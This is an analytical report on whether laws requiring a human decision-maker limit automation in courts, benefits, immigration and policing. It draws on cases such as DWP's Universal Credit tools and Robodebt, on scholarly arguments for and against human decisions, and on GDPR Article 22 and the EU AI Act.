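# Human decision-makers as a limit on automation in courts, public administration and policing

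## What is a human in the loop, and which legal decisions are at issue?

A human in the loop is a person who must act before a decision can take effect. Courts, welfare offices, immigration authorities and police forces now use software that scores, sorts and drafts. But many legal systems require a person to take, or take a real part in, decisions that affect fundamental rights, such as who stays in detention, who gets a benefit and who receives asylum. That requirement may limit how far a state can automate such decisions, and it conflicts with the wish for speed. Researchers on Umeå University's *HYDE*, a project on semi-automated decisions in policing, welfare and online moderation, note that these systems have spread because of political calls for efficiency, while the legal conditions for using them remain largely unexplored.

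### One benefit claim, from intake to appeal

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. Claimants apply online and then write to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) through a digital journal. According to *Urgent Journal Messages*, DWP's official record of one tool used at this intake stage, a machine-learning model predicts from the words of a message whether the writer may be at risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent messages first.

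Sorting comes next. A claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance, and DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a classifier that assesses each request for fraud before the money goes out. The classifier produces a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something. Counsel's *Good decision making* explains that DWP trained the model on past fraudulent claims and that requests scoring above a threshold go to staff for review. DWP's fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* counts 1.4 million advances in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that, over three years, DWP agents rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high-risk.

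Somebody must also establish the facts about income, household and health. Software can compare a claimant's answers with other records. The Independent reported that DWP has an AI matching tool for Employment and Support Allowance, a separate benefit for people whose health limits their work, and that the tool receives the claimant's medical conditions but no other personal details. In its risk assessment, the department considers how the tool might affect the human agent's decision. Software could go further and recommend whether to pay the claim, refuse it or ask for more evidence.

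DWP has told Parliament that a human agent always makes the final decision to determine or deny a payment. It gave a similar assurance in November 2026, when IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported the department's trial of a model that picks claims for review. But by the time an agent decides, a score may already have determined which claimants are examined closely.

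The claimant is owed reasons for a decision, and ordinary web design can obscure them without any AI. The charity Child Poverty Action Group found in *You reap what you code* (2023) that the digital Universal Credit account gave inadequate reasons for decisions and failed to report appeal rights accurately. It is hard for claimants to contest a decision without knowing its grounds at the last stage, when they ask the department to look again and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

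Automation can help or harm people claiming benefits. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, concluded that automation was in many cases leading to significant errors, but also that claimants would benefit if the Department for Work and Pensions automated several processes it still ran by hand.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often use "human in the loop" for anyone involved with an automated system. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), describe a "panoply of roles" that humans might have to play, so some definitions are necessary. A person is *in* the loop if the decision cannot take effect until that person has acted on it. A person is *on* the loop if the system acts by itself but the person monitors it and can intervene. Humans are *out* of the loop if nobody does either.

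A *solely automated decision* is one that an authority takes without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the person has the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome. Since February 2026, the definition that binds British police under the *Data Protection Act 2018* has included the word "meaningful". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a system that uses profiling to work out whether someone is entitled to a benefit, and how much. The decision is solely automated even if a clerk's only role is to type in the data.

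*Decision support* is the more common arrangement. The system supplies a score, draft or recommendation, and a person formally decides. The line between decision support and automated decision-making is blurred by *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool.

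Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the picture of a loop with the causal question of what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person's role is *constitutive*, which they compare to a gate. If the decision comes out anyway, and the person could only have stopped or changed it, the role is *corrective*, like a switch. Suppose an asylum officer falls ill for a week. If the officer has to approve each draft, the files pile up, but if the officer has a day to veto each draft before it goes out, a week's worth of decisions goes out unread. An older, influential scale of automation puts approval and veto on neighbouring levels, as if veto were only slightly more automatic. Baum and Laux treat the difference as one of kind, which seems right, since it determines who suffers the consequences when the human is absent or overworked.

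On this account, a mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. So a clerk who clicks "approve" on every file without reading it is fully in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux treat oversight as corrective work that requires someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A well-prepared person on the loop may therefore protect people better than a careless one in it.

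What a supervisor can do also depends on when they act. A supervisor who watches live can stop a decision before it reaches anyone. One who reads the logs weekly can change the settings for later cases, and one who sets limits in advance shapes what the system may do, but neither helps a person whose case has already been decided.

The classification also depends on what counts as "the decision". The DWP agent is a gate if the decision is the refusal of a Universal Credit advance, but not if it is the choice of which requests to flag, because the model makes that choice without human approval. A department can truthfully describe the agent's role in refusals and leave out the automated flagging.

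### The rights and the deciders

Fundamental rights are those that a constitution or human rights treaty guarantees to people against the state. A government may limit most of them, but only by law, for a legitimate aim, and no further than the aim requires. Automation affects some of these rights more often than others. Bail and detention decisions affect liberty. A score that a defendant cannot examine threatens the right to a fair trial. Fraud checks and police databases intrude on privacy, and a system that treats nationality as a sign of risk raises a question of equality. The rights to social security and asylum differ slightly because they require the state to act, so a delay can harm a person as much as a wrong decision.

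Legal decisions differ in who makes them and what they lead to. A judge is independent of the government, hears both sides and gives a judgment that binds them unless a higher court overturns it. The result can be years in prison. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who receives a score for the risk of reoffending but must still decide on parole or sentence, which is decision support with a human in the loop. Administrative decisions are far more numerous. An official makes them for an agency under a statute, and they result in a payment, a permit, a debt or a refusal, which the person can usually challenge before a tribunal or court. A police officer may have only seconds to decide and acts on suspicion, not proof. An arrest takes effect at once, and a later ruling cannot undo the time already spent in custody. The EDPS points out that a system that selects people for arrest and search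 can harm them before any human assessment leads to their release.

Tools introduced in one of these settings can spread to another. The Basque Country's EPV-R, a scale for predicting severe violence against a partner, started as an aid for police officers and later reached judges.

Immigration cases are administrative, but the stakes can approach those of a criminal trial. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto 2024) classifies the software used in this field by what it contributes to a decision, drawing on Derya Ozkul's 2023 survey of systems in European migration and asylum administration. Solely automated decisions were rare, and all of them were favourable. Norway's immigration directorate lets software grant some family residence and citizenship applications and leaves the rest to caseworkers. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa,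 software issues the authorisation if its checks produce no hit, and national officials handle all other applications. In both systems, only a person can refuse an application. For Palmiotto, the rights at issue in full automation are the right to a reasoned decision and the right to be heard.

*Automated triage* sorts cases into different processing routes. Britain's scheme for EU citizens who wished to stay after Brexit had received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023, and software passed the more complex ones to higher-graded officers. From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office, the interior ministry, also used a "visa streaming" tool that put applicants into three risk levels, based partly on nationality, which exposed some of them to more scrutiny. When two organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office answered that it only allocated applications and did not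 decide them. Before a court could hear the case, the Home Office promised to stop using the tool.

Palmiotto uses the term *automated suspicion* for output that triggers an investigation. One example is a Home Office tool for spotting sham marriages, which rates couples green or red. A red (high-risk) rating has led officials to interview couples, visit their homes, or delay the wedding by up to seventy days. Officials chose each of these steps, but the steps still harmed the couples' private lives.

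*Automated evidence* is the output of an automated system that an authority uses to prove a fact. Canada's refugee tribunal revoked the refugee status of two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, after concluding, mainly from a facial recognition photo comparison, that they were Kenyan and not Somali. Germany's asylum office adds a dialect analysis to the applicant's file, with results such as 60% Levantine Arabic and 20% Gulf Arabic. The right to a fair procedure is at stake because applicants need to see the evidence and respond to it.

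One system can do several of these jobs. For example, the result of the sham-marriage check remains available to the caseworker who later decides on permanent residence. Outside the first group, a person formally makes the decision, so a ban on solely automated decisions may not apply to the software.

### The argument for a ceiling

The reasoning from a human requirement to a limit on automation has four steps.

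1. For decisions that affect fundamental rights, the law demands a person's real involvement. A signature is not enough.
2. Real involvement needs time, information and authority. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this into staffing: a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, training, an explicit power to override (that is, to depart from the system's output), and more than one independent reviewer where a decision has legal effects.
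3. These things do not grow with computing power. A faster processor drafts more decisions in an hour, but the caseworker's hour stays the same length. In a case on the screening of airline passengers, as Palmiotto recounts, the EU's Court of Justice held that states must give their authorities the material and human resources for non-automated review.
4. So automation of the decision has a ceiling, and the supply of competent people sets it. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto make a related point about EU law in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025): the acceptable scope of automation always depends on the scope of human involvement.

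The limit on automation applies to the decision itself. An authority can still fully automate the sorting of messages or the arithmetic of an award.

If *R* reviewers each have *H* hours a year and a proper review takes *t* hours, they can decide at most *R × H / t* cases a year. For illustration, if a person had to spend ten minutes on each of the 1.4 million Universal Credit advances, the reviews would take about 233,000 hours, or some 146 people working 1,600 hours a year. Doubling the software's speed would not change the number of people needed, but cutting the review to one minute would reduce it to about 15.

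An authority can remove the limit that human review places on automation by keeping the person and dropping the review, but it then loses the protection that justified the requirement. Approving a system's output without examining it is usually called *rubber-stamping*. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise fully automated system that includes humans only as a stamp. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019 and sent out debt notices, had staff who were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS recounts that many processed them without proper review, under targets that put the volume of notices ahead of their accuracy. Koulu, in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, warns that human oversight can in this way become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies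 the automation without protecting anyone's rights.

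## Why should a person make these decisions?

When a person merely approves what software decides, how much is lost depends on what the person was supposed to contribute. Some reasons for having a person decide are about results, for example that people notice mistakes software misses. Others are about the process and would hold even if the software never made a mistake. The difference matters because software is improving. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) consider the argument from results plausible for now but expect it to weaken as the technology develops, so they look for a firmer one.

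Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) argues that no general right to a human decision exists, and treats Taylor's story, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, as perhaps the most powerful challenge to that view. If cleaner records would have prevented the refusal, her case supports cleaner records as much as it supports having a person always check, which is the conclusion most people would draw. Showing that a person should make the decision requires a further reason.

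### Dignity and being heard

The most familiar reason is that people should be able to put their side to someone who listens. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, wrote in 1978 that adjudication differs from other ways of settling matters because the affected person takes part by presenting proofs and arguments. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, adds that hearings respect people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. The argument assumes that the state owes people this respect when it decides about their rights, and that only someone who understands an argument can show that respect. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) points out that, on Fuller's view, automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms if machines cannot respond to reasons.

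Huq is unimpressed by the word "dignity". A 2011 survey found five meanings of it in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices. His more damaging objection is that a human hearing can itself be an indignity. A powerful stranger goes through your failings in a few minutes, perhaps in public, and may simply dislike you. A welfare claimant might well prefer an impersonal screen. A criminal court may be as baffling as an algorithm to a defendant without legal training.

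Human hearings are often bad, which is a reason to improve them, but someone who wants a hearing may still have a claim to one. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan holds that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on their taking part as equals. Huq doesn't find this idea compelling, but he admits that he may lack a complete answer to it.

In September 2020 Chen and colleagues tested whether ordinary people feel that a hearing before a machine is worth less. They gave 1,710 Americans, sampled to match the national population, one of three stories about a man called John Smith, who wants a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He loses in every story. The experimenters varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether an outsider could trace how each factor had affected the decision. They described both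 the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing added 0.30 points and a traceable decision added 0.31. The algorithm's disadvantage did not differ significantly between the camera and the prison term, which is surprising if people mainly want a human for grave moral decisions.

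A second experiment, in March 2021, presented only the bail story to 5,086 people. The algorithm's penalty was 0.58 points, while a hearing added 0.29 points and traceability added 0.30. Both features helped the algorithm about as much as they helped the human judge. An algorithm that offered a hearing and a traceable decision therefore scored about the same as a human judge who offered neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". A human judge who also held a hearing would be ahead again, but the comparison is still realistic because many official decisions involve no hearing.

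Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and whether John felt he had a voice for only 2%. If these estimates are right, much of the preference is a belief about results, and it could fade as machines gain a reputation for accuracy. But the estimates depend on the assumption that nothing unmeasured drives both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which Chen and colleagues say no data can verify. The participants were also guessing at the feelings of a fictional man, and people whose own liberty is at stake may care more about being heard.

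### Judgment where rules run out

In a *rule-bound decision*, the law fixes the outcome once the facts are clear, while a *discretionary decision* leaves the authority a choice between outcomes. Lawmakers leave such choices because they can't foresee every case. The argument for having a person make them is that a person can notice something relevant that nobody listed in advance.

Huq's first objection is that many of the decisions states actually automate depend on a closed set of facts, as eligibility for a benefit often does. If the statute counts only income, savings and household size, a moving letter about anything else cannot legally change the answer, whoever reads it. He also thinks discretion has a poor record. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm on paper, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences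 then rose sharply, and almost doubled in some jurisdictions. One study found that a defendant could get a sentence six months longer just by being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies found that racial disparities also grew.

Still, Huq concedes a good deal to the defenders of human judgment. He thinks machines suit high-volume predictions with plenty of past data, including the predictive side of bail and sentencing. He leaves decisions with an ethical component to people, at least until someone can "settle morals by machine". On that view, software could estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, but a person would have to decide how to weigh that risk against the defendant's youth or remorse.

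People also ask to be judged on their own conduct, not on what others like them have done. Huq illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees a blue screen. If the screen was not in fact blue, the owner was unlucky, but something went wrong with the friend's eyesight. Only the friend's evidence depends on what actually happened. Punishing people on statistical evidence like the owner's gives them no incentive to behave, because their behaviour does not affect that evidence. This makes it a weak basis for blaming someone for a past act. Huq finds it acceptable for predictions, which make up most present uses, and he notes that an authority can also give a machine individual evidence.

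When Huq wrote, a machine-learning tool needed a precisely specified target, such as "fails to appear in court". Language models can read a whole case file in ordinary prose and write a judgment, so researchers can now compare them with judges directly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The appeal was a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, presented in four versions that varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

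Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges were strongly affected by sympathy but not by precedent. They tried to prompt the model to decide more like a human judge, but this did not work.

University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* includes a comment that the judges' susceptibility to "legally irrelevant" factors shows either their fallibility or their superior wisdom. Which it shows probably depends on the task. A defendant's likeability has no bearing on whether a conviction was legally sound, so the model looks like the better judge on this appeal. At sentencing, the law often requires judges to consider character and circumstances, so indifference to them would be a defect. Only 31 judges were spread over four versions, so the evidence on human judges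 is also rather thin.

A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more technical question, in which the law was either a firm rule or a looser standard. The newer GPT model followed the law consistently under both. The judges followed it somewhat more often under the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant, and they made errors even then. It is getting hard to argue that humans should decide technical questions like this because they do it better. Posner still called the replacement of judges unlikely any time soon, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture he gave about this work.

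### Reasons that the decider can own

Someone who loses a case can reasonably want the considerations that actually led to the result, not just a plausible text, and want them from somebody prepared to take responsibility for them. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) develops this into an argument against AI judges, even perfectly accurate ones. The argument is that a valid judgment has to rest on a rationale, and even a system that could predict exactly how a good judge would rule would rely instead on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

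*Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes Nevada's plan to use a tool in appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, produce its own analysis and recommend a ruling, with the aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agreed would sign the decision. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy, so agreeing would be less trouble. If the referee spends only five minutes on an appeal, it is hard to say whether the claimant receives the referee's reasons or the tool's.

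The reasons people give for their decisions are not always the real ones either. In Spamann and Klöhn's original experiment, the judges' written opinions discussed precedent and policy but left out the personal traits that had swayed them. Chen and colleagues cite Jon Kleinberg, Cass Sunstein and two co-authors, who argue that algorithms offer "far greater" visibility into what goes into a decision, and so a better chance of catching discrimination. Huq adds that the state often gives no reasons at all, for example when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He also thinks that machine decisions have reasons, which the designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. Because these reasons are fixed in code, officials can't easily change them afterwards.

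The designers' reasons explain why a system counts income, but not why it refused a particular claim or whether it read the payslip correctly. That seems a sound reply to Huq, though it doesn't fully justify having a person decide. An appeal court can test a machine's stated grounds as well as a judge's, and both may be a poor guide to what really produced the result. The remaining argument for a person is that giving a reason commits a judge. The next litigant is likely to quote it, and the judge then has to follow it or explain the change. This commitment matters a good deal when a judge writes public opinions, but very little when a referee signs a draft.

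### Accountability

One argument is that when an authority wrongly detains somebody, a person should have to answer for it by explaining the decision, putting it right and perhaps losing their job. Software can't do this in a way that matters, because it has nothing to lose. The argument also depends on the premise that blaming the organisation is not enough, since no one tends to be held responsible when responsibility is spread over a whole department.

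However, making a named person responsible for a decision can also weaken accountability. The Robodebt staff from the last section were formally responsible for notices they had no real chance to check. If such a person takes the blame, the people who designed the system and set the targets are more likely to escape it than if no human had been in the loop. So accountability is a good reason to have a person decide only if that person has real control. Otherwise it is a reason to hold ministers and managers liable.

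Human decision-makers also serve political accountability, because a state that needs people to carry out its decisions can do only as much as those people will do. With full automation, each further use of power requires few extra resources. Huq gives the example of armed drones. If keeping a human role slows their use without doing much harm to the war effort, he suggests, one might speak of an obligation to keep it. He also sees some value in giving officials limited discretion at the end of the process to second-guess lawmakers.

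But he doubts that an individual right would secure any of this, because scattered people who depend on the state are badly placed to restrain it by each demanding a human review. He would rather have audits and other institutional checks. This is a fair criticism of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which he reads as letting individuals opt out of automated decisions. It has less force against a law that requires the authority to put a person in charge of every case, because that duty doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

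### Role-reversibility

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue from democratic equality that people who make decisions about others should be subject to the same kind of decision themselves, so that the two sides could in principle swap places. They call this *role-reversibility*. It prompts the decision-maker to think "that could have been me", and it makes a judgment a form of self-rule instead of something imposed from outside.

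Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror comes from the general public, returns to it afterwards, and could one day be the defendant. They consider this one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim it is why juries arose. A machine doesn't meet this condition, however accurate it is, because nobody can put it on trial or send it to prison, so they say the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until robots are also defendants.

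*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) makes what is probably the best objection, which is that role-reversibility is a formal ideal serving deeper ends that AI judges might achieve some other way. Suppose we want judges to be vulnerable so that they won't be careless with other people's liberty. A machine that is never careless doesn't need to be vulnerable. The ideal may then be pointless for AI judges even if it is necessary for human ones.

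Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. Huq had already answered a version of this argument by pointing out that mercy is discretionary, so no one is entitled to it, and that it has become rare even in criminal justice. But a person with no right to mercy might still have a right to a judge who is capable of it, just as a prisoner may ask for a pardon without being entitled to receive one. The disagreement is then about whether a machine could be capable of mercy, and neither side has a test for that.

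The argument is also weaker in some areas than in others. It fits juries well and welfare reasonably well, since a benefits officer could lose their job and have to claim benefits. It fits immigration badly, because an officer who is a citizen of the country will never have to seek asylum there. Decision-makers are therefore least likely to trade places with the people they judge in one of the areas where mistakes are most dangerous.

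### A better machine instead of a human?

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He notes that people choose a system's data, features and goal, so every automated decision involves humans in a loose sense. A right to a human decision therefore adds something only if it requires a person to act *after* the machine has classified someone. The question is then whether adding that step does more good than harm.

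Huq thinks human review usually does harm. A reviewer will correct some of the machine's errors and introduce new ones, and he reads the research on overrides as showing that the new errors tend to outnumber the corrections. Limiting review to people who lose doesn't solve the problem. Besides the Catherine Taylors, whom the machine refused wrongly, there will be claimants it refused correctly, whom Huq calls Elizabeth Taylors. They will appeal too, some with false stories, and the reviewer can't reliably tell the two groups apart. Money and education will influence who appeals. Wrong reversals also do harm, such as a crime by someone released on bail or the loss of a benefit that another person needed more. Reviewing single cases also takes time away from testing the system, which could fix the same error for everybody.

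Huq's answer to Catherine Taylor is that the most pertinent question is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it got her own case wrong. This is reasonable for predictions. If a tool gives a man a 30% risk of reoffending and he doesn't reoffend, it isn't clear that the tool made a mistake. But Taylor's case was about an entitlement, and whether she qualified for housing assistance was a fact that somebody could check in the records. If the law grants a benefit to each person who qualifies, a low error rate across all applicants does little for her.

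"Well-calibrated" needs defining too. Huq's minimum is that a tool should not rely on flawed training data and should meet common industry standards, and he leaves the details of privacy, equality and due process for later. Equality is hard to specify. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people in group A would reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in group B. A tool catches 80% of the future reoffenders in both groups, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It still wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend, which is 20%, but only 4 of the 80 in group B, which is 5%. No tool can make all three rates equal across the groups unless it is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Somebody has to choose which kind of error matters more, and better engineering can't settle that. Huq agrees that this is a problem of equity, not accuracy, and points out that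 human deciders face it as well.

Other scholars press the comparison with humans harder. The administrative lawyer Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that human decision-making is itself a flawed procedure, subject to fatigue and bias, so the question is always which of two imperfect procedures does better. Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) emphasises what he calls noise. Two officials can decide the same case differently, and one official can decide it differently on different days, while an algorithm that applies fixed weights to the same facts gives the same answer. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Solove and Matsumi reply that such arguments are too quick to infer from human failings that machines would do better. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that a comparison of error rates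 leaves out. They have a point, though it helps the claimant only if the official has time to consider such things.

The public may also want a person to decide. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices, which found far fewer of them. Huq presents this as a warning. Shany (2023) gives some reason to take such pressure seriously, because the case for a new human right has in the past rested on broad political support as well as on moral argument and an analysis of the problem. But support can change, and Coglianese suggests in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that people may in time start calling for decisions by AI.

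Even scholars who worry about automation have begun to give up on the right in its present form. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) reviews its purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed to serve any of them. His remedy differs from Huq's in that he wants the law to protect human agency by other means as well as through humans in the loop.

### Reasons that would hold against a perfect machine

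Arguments for human decision-makers that rest on machines' current weaknesses soon become outdated. In 2022 Chen and colleagues supported the view that machines hear without understanding by citing a 2017 test in which a few irrelevant, ungrammatical phrases cut some reading systems' accuracy from over 75% to 7%. In 2025 GPT-4o decided a war crimes appeal and ignored the irrelevant material better than federal judges did. People who defend human decision-makers only because humans catch errors will probably need a new argument fairly soon, at least for rule-bound decisions.

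The philosopher John Tasioulas defends human decision-making on grounds that don't depend on AI making errors. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he argues that the procedure matters as well as the outcome. Patients mostly want a cancer diagnosis to be right, but with a criminal sentence it also matters that the person passing it can take responsibility for it and stands in a reciprocal relationship with the defendant, as one citizen to another. His argument combines being heard, accountability and role-reversibility. Paar (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from constitutional law, arguing that AI and judging are structurally incompatible, that better models won't change this, and that a country that wanted AI judges would have to rethink what courts are for in a democracy.

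Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker is little more than an aesthetic preference, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. He may be right about our children, but people get used to many things, including some they were right to object to. A prediction about future attitudes therefore can't settle whether a defendant loses something when no person judges him.

If these process-based reasons are sound, they require more human involvement than the argument from errors does. An audit team or a second machine can catch errors by sampling. But to hear a defendant, or to take responsibility for sending him to prison, someone has to make the decision personally. A reviewer who glances at a finished draft has neither heard the defendant nor taken responsibility for the sentence. These reasons are much weaker when the outcome is a matter of arithmetic. A housing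 benefit claimant, for example, has a strong interest in receiving the correct amount but little interest in whether a person calculated it.

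## Which laws restrict fully automated decisions?

Europe's general laws do not require a person to decide every case in which someone's rights are at stake. EU data protection law forbids solely automated decisions but allows them under broad exceptions. The EU's AI Act allows automated systems as long as people are able to supervise them. Both laws apply across sectors, so they bind banks as well as benefits offices.

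### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people. Article 22 protects people from solely automated decisions that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The rule doesn't apply to a system that falls outside any part of this definition.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". Refusing a benefit clearly counts as one, but it is less clear whether a score that someone else relies on does. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

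A decision can be "solely automated" without machine learning. A simple program that compares an applicant's income with a threshold and sends out a refusal qualifies. The processing may also include profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health or reliability. Article 22 doesn't cover a decision in which a person plays a real part, even if software influences it. But after SCHUFA, the rule may still apply if an authority's officials draw strongly on a score.

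A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or status. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the denial of child or housing benefit and the refusal of entry to a country as examples. The GDPR's own examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Nearly every final decision on detention, benefits or asylum has legal or similarly significant effects. Intermediate steps are more doubtful. Moving a message up a queue probably doesn't count, but a red rating that leads to home visits and a delayed wedding might.

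In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An authority that fully automates a decision when no exception applies therefore breaks the law even if nobody complains. The article's wording, a "right not to be subject" to such a decision, could suggest that it applies only once the person objects, and Huq read it in 2020 as an opt-out. The Court's reading somewhat weakens Huq's objection that individuals acting separately are poor enforcers.

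### How a state can use the exceptions

An organisation may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. States rely on authorising laws because the other two exceptions are of little use to them. A decision on an asylum claim, for example, doesn't involve a contract. Consent must be free, and it rarely is when the authority asking for it controls the person's income or liberty.

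Suppose a government asks parliament to let its grants agency decide student grant applications by solely automated means, and to give applicants thirty days to ask for a review by an official. Article 22 itself requires only that the law lay down "suitable measures" to protect the applicants. It doesn't require the government to show that automation is necessary, as a company relying on the contract exception must. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights would still require the law to be proportionate.

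Reviewing decisions only on request can save a lot of staff time. Suppose 100,000 students apply and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every application would take about 16,700 hours, but if only 3% of applicants ask for a review, it would take 500. Under the authorising law, an official now reviews a case after the decision instead of before it, and only if the student asks. A student who doesn't notice an error, or can't face another form, gets no human review.

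Students may not get even that much. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This minimum doesn't apply to decisions authorised by law, for which each legislature chooses its own safeguards. Recital 71, an explanatory passage at the front of the GDPR, includes human intervention and an explanation among the suitable safeguards for all three exceptions, but recitals guide interpretation and are not binding in the way articles are.

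The GDPR obliges an online lender to offer its customers human review of automated decisions, but a benefits agency acting under statute may have to do so only if its own legislature required it. This seems backwards, since the agency usually has more power over people's lives. The best defence is that people can normally appeal against an authority's decision to a tribunal or court, while a rejected borrower often can't, and that an elected parliament has at least debated the automation. But the right to appeal is of limited help when the appeal takes months and the claimant needs the money for this month's rent.

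Sensitive data gets extra protection. A solely automated decision may not be based on information about matters such as health, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require suitable safeguards. The rule affects many of the decisions this report covers, because disability benefits depend on health and asylum claims often depend on religion or politics. A separate EU directive sets its own version of the rule for police forces and criminal courts.

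### The AI Act asks for supervision

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, resembles a product safety law and centres on high-risk AI systems. These include systems that evaluate eligibility for public benefits, help officials examine asylum applications, assess the risk of reoffending, or help judges research and apply the law. The Act permits all of these uses but imposes duties on the company that builds the system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

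Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which is an unusual statutory requirement. A designer can put a warning on the screen, but it is hard to see how they could guarantee that overseers stay aware of the bias.

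Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not mention time. "Support" could arguably include it, but the Act sets no maximum caseload of the kind the EDPS recommends in its checklist, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. If an authority gave a well-trained officer the power to override anything but assigned her 400 files a day, whether it breached Article 26 would depend on how a regulator or court interpreted "support".

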